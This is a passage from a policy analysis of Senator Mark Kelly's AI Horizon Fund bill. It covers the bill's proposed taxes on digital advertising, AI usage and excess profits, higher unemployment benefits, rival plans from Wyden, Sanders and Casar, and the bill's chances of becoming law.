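Senator Ron Wyden's bill deals with unemployment benefits in much more detail, and it has three co-sponsors, including the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. Blake reports that it would allow benefits to last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent. This saves money in good years, but it could miss people who lose their jobs to AI while the wider economy is healthy. Even the 12 million unemployed that Kelly warned of at Brookings would be only about 7 percent of the workforce. Some states could reach 8.5 percent well before the country as a whole.

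Wyden's bill would also help people the existing system leaves out. The Senate text has sections on part-time workers, on who counts as an employee, and on how much previous work a person needs to qualify. It also includes a "jobseeker allowance," a term that usually means a basic payment for people without the work history to claim regular benefits. If Wyden's version works that way, it could support graduates who can't find a first job, who wouldn't receive Kelly's higher benefits. The bill would also provide "transition wages" during retraining, which addresses one of the main costs Hyman found in TAA.

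Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes a House bill to address mass unemployment. It would tax some uses of AI, especially those that cut jobs, and spend the money on creating new jobs. Kelly's service jobs are a narrower version of the same idea.

Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who accept a lower-paying job. TAA included a version for workers aged 50 and over, which paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and estimated that the program paid for itself.

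Wage insurance would also fix a weakness in Kelly's plan. Suppose the Arizona worker who used to earn $1,200 a week gets an offer of $800. Under his bill, the worker would receive $900 a week by staying unemployed, so until the benefits ran out, taking the job would mean losing $100 a week. With wage insurance, the job would bring in $1,000. Wage insurance does nothing for people who can't find a job, but Congress could offer it alongside higher benefits. It suits the future McKinsey forecasts, in which millions of people change occupation and some take a pay cut. Higher benefits would matter more if Kelly's warning about mass unemployment came true.

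## Who would pay, and could the plan become law?

Large technology companies would pay, through new taxes on digital advertising, AI usage and excess profits. Kelly makes a fair case that they owe the public something, but his taxes are only loosely tied to the job losses he wants to remedy. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress, but they would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The taxes probably won't become law before 2029.

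### Do AI companies owe the public anything?

In the roadmap, Senator Mark Kelly's office says America leads in AI because of its schools, infrastructure and strong middle class. Kelly argues that companies profiting from those foundations should help maintain them. In his floor speech, excerpted by Blog for Arizona, he also argued that the companies should contribute because they trained their technology on humanity's work.

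Neither argument depends on anyone losing a job, so Kelly can answer the objection that his taxes would hit firms that displace no workers. A company whose software only helps doctors write up their notes has still drawn on public research. But a bakery also depends on public schools and roads, and it pays for them through ordinary taxes. Kelly needs a reason for AI companies to pay more than that. His best reason is that AI developers, unlike a bakery buying flour, took much of their training text without paying the people who wrote it.

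That still leaves open who should get the money. If the models draw on everyone's knowledge, everyone has a claim, including people whose jobs are safe. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont starts from the same idea, that AI "is built on the collective knowledge of humanity," according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. He would use some of the proceeds to pay dividends to taxpayers, which fits that idea better than a fund for workers does.

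In an endorsement that Senator Mark Kelly's office published, former Microsoft president Jon Shirley gave a better reason to focus on workers. He wrote that the companies bringing in AI "should pay to fix the societal harms it will cause." But on that view, a company's tax should rise with the harm its products do.

Ramzanali (2026) makes a more practical case in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, one that Congress could accept without deciding who owns humanity's knowledge. He argues that existing tax breaks help pay for the AI boom, and that the government would lose more revenue if AI caused job losses. A worker earning $50,000 and their employer together pay $7,650 a year in Social Security and Medicare taxes. If software takes over the job, those payments stop just as the worker may need public help.

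### How the AI Horizon Fund would work

The bill keeps two of Kelly's revenue ideas from the roadmap, advertising and windfall profits, and adds a tax on AI usage. Roll Call's account of the bill doesn't mention the charges for power, water and land that he had also suggested. As Roll Call describes it, the fund would work like this:

1. Congress would appropriate $30 billion, so that programs could start before any tax money arrived.
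2. The largest technology companies would pay the three taxes into the fund.
3. The fund would pay for worker programs and higher unemployment benefits, overseen by a council of AI experts, including some from labor, higher education and workforce development.
4. The fund would gradually pay the $30 billion back to the Treasury.

Taxpayers would lend the start-up money. If the taxes raised less than Kelly expects, repaying the loan would leave less for the programs, or Congress would have to forgive it. In the roadmap, he suggested taking some of the initial money from federal programs that are no longer useful, but he didn't name any.

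The mandatory spending Kelly proposes in the roadmap would protect the fund from the yearly budget fight. But a trust fund can still run short. Fuel taxes no longer cover the Highway Trust Fund's spending, so Congress has repeatedly topped it up with general revenue.

Kelly wants the fund's managers to be free from short-term political and business pressure. Their independence would depend largely on who appoints the council and whether it can refuse a bad grant. Colleges and unions could receive money for training, so council members from these groups would need to stay out of decisions about their own organizations.

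### What the three taxes would reach

The advertising tax would probably be the most dependable of the three because online advertising is already a huge business. Roll Call gives no rates or thresholds for any of the taxes, but at a hypothetical rate of 5 percent, a company with $100 billion in advertising revenue would owe $5 billion, whether or not it made a profit.

But the tax is only weakly linked to job losses. A social network could owe billions without replacing any workers, while an AI developer that sells subscriptions to employers might owe almost nothing. Kelly's original idea was narrower, since the roadmap refers to profits from advertising tools "powered by AI." Companies might also pass the tax on to advertisers. When Britain introduced a 2 percent tax on digital services in 2020, Google added a 2 percent fee to ads shown there.

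The usage tax comes closer to taxing the work AI does, but the bill measures that work oddly. Leahey (2026), who writes for Bloomberg Tax, pointed out that it taxes "computational processing" but defines a unit as 10 kilobytes of binary data, or roughly 1,700 words of plain text. A chatbot could handle a customer's complaint in less than one unit, while a three-megabyte picture made for fun would use 300. A model might also work for hours on an engineering problem and return a single page.

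If the tax applies to the data that AI generates, as Roll Call reports, the amount owed would depend mostly on file size, and companies could reduce it by compressing their files. A tax on revenue from AI services, another option Ramzanali lists, would at least reflect what customers think the work is worth. Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, limited his proposal to large-scale corporate use, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. He said only that the rate would be a fraction of a cent.

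An excess profits tax applies only to profit above some normal level. If Congress set the normal return at 10 percent, a company that had invested $50 billion and earned $12 billion would have $7 billion of excess profit. This tax best fits Kelly's complaint that companies are "getting rich". It should also discourage investment the least, because a project that earns just enough to be worthwhile owes nothing extra. But a developer that spends heavily on research and computing power may report little profit for years, even if its sales grow quickly.

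The fund's income would depend on how well technology companies are doing, while its costs would depend largely on unemployment. Both could rise if AI made companies rich by replacing workers. In an ordinary recession, income would fall as costs rose, because businesses cut their advertising just as more people claim benefits. The fund would need to save in good years to remain reliable during a recession.

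### How far would $30 billion go?

Kelly's office didn't immediately respond when Roll Call asked how much the taxes might raise each year. Gene Sperling called the bill's revenue proposals "admirably detailed" in his endorsement. But without an estimate, we can't tell whether the taxes would pay for what Kelly has promised.

The $30 billion in start-up money would provide $2,500 for each of the 12 million workers whom McKinsey expected to change occupation, enough for a short course but not for a degree. The same sum would pay the full $23,400 in benefits for about 1.28 million people like the Arizona worker who had earned $1,200 a week.

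Arizona's state benefits would already cover up to $8,320 of that cost, so the fund might have to add only $15,080 for this worker. At that amount, $30 billion would cover almost 2 million people. The new taxes would add more money each year.

But higher benefits would cost a lot even if AI displaced nobody. In a year without a recession, about 5 million people draw benefits for about 15 weeks each. If the bill added $300 a week to each payment, the increase would cost $22.5 billion a year, and the start-up money would last about 16 months with nothing left for training or service jobs.

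Other AI taxes might raise much less than that. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed denying AI data centers bonus depreciation, a tax break that lets businesses deduct the cost of equipment sooner. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson estimate in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that this would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. Kelly's taxes would have to raise about seven and a half times as much just to pay for the higher benefits in this example.

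### Would the taxes slow innovation?

Even Lautz and his co-authors at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that is usually skeptical of new taxes, estimate that Warner's proposal would reduce long-run growth by less than 0.05 percent. Kelly's taxes are different and would probably have to be much larger, so the estimate doesn't apply directly to them. But it suggests that Congress can raise tens of billions of dollars from the industry without doing much damage to the economy.

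The design matters more than the total. Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that the same three analysts consider taxing profits the better way to share in AI's gains without hurting American competitiveness. They were responding to the data center proposals, and they may well prefer the ordinary corporate tax to a special one for AI. But their reasoning still favors Kelly's excess profits tax over his usage tax, which would raise the price of AI for every business that uses it.

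In *Mark Kelly's government-heavy approach to AI*, Robb argues that most of the economic gains will come from ordinary companies adopting AI, so slowing adoption would be costly. He was criticizing the roadmap's call for employers to consult workers and unions, but the same objection could be made to a usage tax. Robb still thinks a broader safety net could be justified if AI destroys jobs much faster than it creates them.

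Kelly wants to tax AI to raise revenue, but some opponents of AI taxes attack a different goal, slowing the displacement of workers. Bloomberg Tax's editorial *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026) rejects taxes with that goal as an attempt "to hold back the tide." Kelly said in his floor speech that he wasn't asking the country to abandon innovation. Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI* treats his roadmap as part of a Democratic shift from restricting AI models toward taxing the industry to pay for public programs.

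In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that lawmakers are choosing a tax before deciding what it is for. Their criticism applies to Kelly, who has combined three taxes that suit different purposes. If he mainly wants money for workers, he could drop the usage tax, which is awkward to define, and lose little.

The Tax Foundation named Kelly among the advocates of AI taxes before he introduced his bill, and warned against tailoring tax policy to AI when its economic effects could vary so widely. His plan partly allows for that uncertainty, because an excess profits tax would raise little if the AI boom faded. The advertising tax, however, would apply regardless of how AI affected jobs.

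### Rival ways to tax AI

The table sets Kelly's plan beside those of Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas.

| | Kelly | Sanders | Casar |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies pay | Taxes on digital advertising, AI usage and excess profits | Half of their stock, once | A tax on AI tokens |
| Who pays | The largest technology companies | Companies with more than $200 million a year in AI sales | Big AI companies |
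| What the money buys | Worker programs and higher unemployment benefits | Dividends, education, health care and housing | Jobs in building, infrastructure, child care and elder care |

Sanders's definition of an AI business extends beyond chatbot makers to data centers, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics, according to Thomson Reuters. A company could pay by issuing new shares, so it wouldn't need cash. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government, leaving its existing owners with half of the company.

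Taking company stock avoids the problem of companies that grow quickly without reporting a profit, because the public would own part of their future value. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) says the broader idea of sharing AI profits with the public has supporters in the industry. But the shares would provide no money to help workers until the companies paid dividends or the government sold. The government would also be regulating companies whose share price it wanted to rise. Kelly's taxes are better suited to helping people who lose their jobs in the next few years.

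*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes Casar's proposal to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Tokens are a more sensible unit than 10 kilobytes because developers already price their services by the token. But they aren't a good measure of job losses, since a student's homework question can use as many tokens as an insurance claim.

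Representative Greg Casar's office says the tax rate would go up if unemployment rose, so that the jobs program could grow with the need for it. This addresses the mismatch between income and costs in Kelly's fund. But companies would face a higher tax rate during a recession, even one unrelated to AI.

Congress could also raise money without defining AI. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group, recommends acting against offshore tax havens and changing depreciation rules so that they no longer favor automation over hiring, according to Thomson Reuters. OpenAI has suggested higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, or new taxes related to automated labor, Bloomberg Tax reported. General taxes, such as those on capital gains and corporate income, would be harder to avoid by relabeling a product than a tax on AI. But they would spread the cost across all kinds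 of businesses and investors, which would benefit AI companies like OpenAI.

### Who supports the bill?

Besides the Teamsters and the teachers' union, Kelly's supporters include several former officials from Democratic administrations, such as Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, and Bharat Ramamurti, a former deputy director of the National Economic Council. Erika McEntarfer, who used to run the Bureau of Labor Statistics, praised the bill's attention to both new workers and people displaced mid-career.

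Some supporters could benefit directly. A Teamsters local in Arizona welcomed the bill's support for apprenticeships, which unions often help to run. Shirley's endorsement is more surprising because of his career at Microsoft, but he no longer speaks for the company.

Leahey has criticized the bill itself, while most other objections concern the roadmap or taxes proposed by others. Not everyone in the industry opposes paying more. The Tax Foundation counts Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among the advocates of AI taxes, though supporting a tax in principle is easier than accepting a particular rate.

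Not all Republicans oppose taxing AI companies. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a frequent critic of the companies, called the push to tax them "not bad," according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*. He was talking about the general idea, not Kelly's bill, which had no co-sponsors when it was introduced.

### Could it become law?

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, which realistically leaves too little time to pass a major tax bill. Kelly can reintroduce his bill in the next Congress under a new number. Democrats won both houses in the November midterms, so his party will then decide which bills get hearings and votes.

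Democrats haven't agreed on a plan. Senator Ron Wyden is in line to chair the Senate Finance Committee, which handles taxes and unemployment insurance, and he has his own proposals on both. Kelly's ideas may have a better chance of becoming law as part of a Wyden bill than as a separate act.

On 2 December 2026, Kelly promoted his bill at a Georgetown University event where some of the participants could shape a plan to replace it. After his conversation, the program from the Economic Dignity Lab and Washington Center for Equitable Growth had a panel on other ways to help workers adjust to AI. The program also included a new proposal by Sperling and Jacob Leibenluft, a visiting fellow at Equitable Growth, and listed a tax adviser from the Finance Committee among the panelists.

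The Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House, so Kelly would need a partner there or a House tax bill to attach his plan to. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. But Kelly's plan is made up largely of taxes and mandatory spending, which Congress can pass with a simple majority through a process called budget reconciliation.

The president can still veto a reconciliation bill, and an override takes two-thirds of both houses. In his floor speech, Kelly attacked Trump for calling Americans' fears about AI a "hoax." Trump has softened since then. In early November, according to Reuters, he said he didn't mind guardrails if they wouldn't leave the country far behind China. Signing a tax on American technology companies would be a much bigger step, especially since he has threatened tariffs on countries that tax those companies' digital services.

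Higher unemployment benefits could come sooner than the taxes if the economy turned bad. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for the package that contained the extra $600 a week in benefits, and Trump signed it. The government borrowed the money. A sudden wave of layoffs might produce a similar deal, in which workers got much of the help Kelly wants and AI companies paid nothing extra.
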